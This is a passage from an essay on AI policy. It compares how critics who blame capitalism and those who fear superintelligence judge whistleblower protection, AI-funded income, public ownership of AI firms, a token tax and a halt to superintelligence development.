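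### Where the policies part

The two camps can support many of the same laws. Timnit Gebru, who has little patience with talk of extinction, and GovAI both want stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in software, campaigns against autonomous weapons alongside people who expect superintelligence. The camps disagree over remedies that change who owns AI or who benefits from it.

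| Policy | If capitalism is the whole problem | If capitalism worsens a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes mistreatment and false claims | Exposes those and unsafe systems too |
| Income for everyone, paid from AI profits | Removes most of the reason for fear | Protects living standards but leaves people dependent on whoever pays |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Removes the cause | Removes the profit motive but leaves technical failure and rivalry between states |
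| A halt to building superintelligence | Unnecessary, since the technology isn't the threat | Necessary whoever owns it |

In the This Is Hell! interview *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely said that how to use the wealth created by automated labour is a political question. Many socialists would answer that the state should share it out. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only shifts the problem, because citizens who once paid for the government would live on its payments. The government would gain power over them just as they lost power over it.

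*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on the use of AI, runs into this difficulty. It warns that governments which live on taxes from AI will stop caring about their citizens, but its remedy is also a tax on AI. It proposes passing the law early, while governments still have a reason to help. That might secure the payments for a time, but a later government that didn't need its voters could repeal the law. The paper also wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and so misses the harder problem that a government can keep people comfortable and still ignore them.

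Public ownership raises a similar worry. In June 2026, according to Butterick, an AI company's chief executive had reportedly proposed that the American government buy a stake in his firm. Butterick would rather tax the company, because a government that owned shares in it might hesitate to regulate it. A socialist might still welcome the purchase as a first step toward public ownership.

Lovely now favours stopping altogether. He writes that he spent a long time looking for milder proposals so that important people would take him seriously, then decided that this was itself unserious. His model is the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning President Reagan towards arms control. Someone who shares Doctorow's view could still vote for a ban on superintelligence as an easy way to hurt companies he dislikes. That alliance would end if a government took over the companies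 and continued the same research, because only Lovely would still have a reason to protest.
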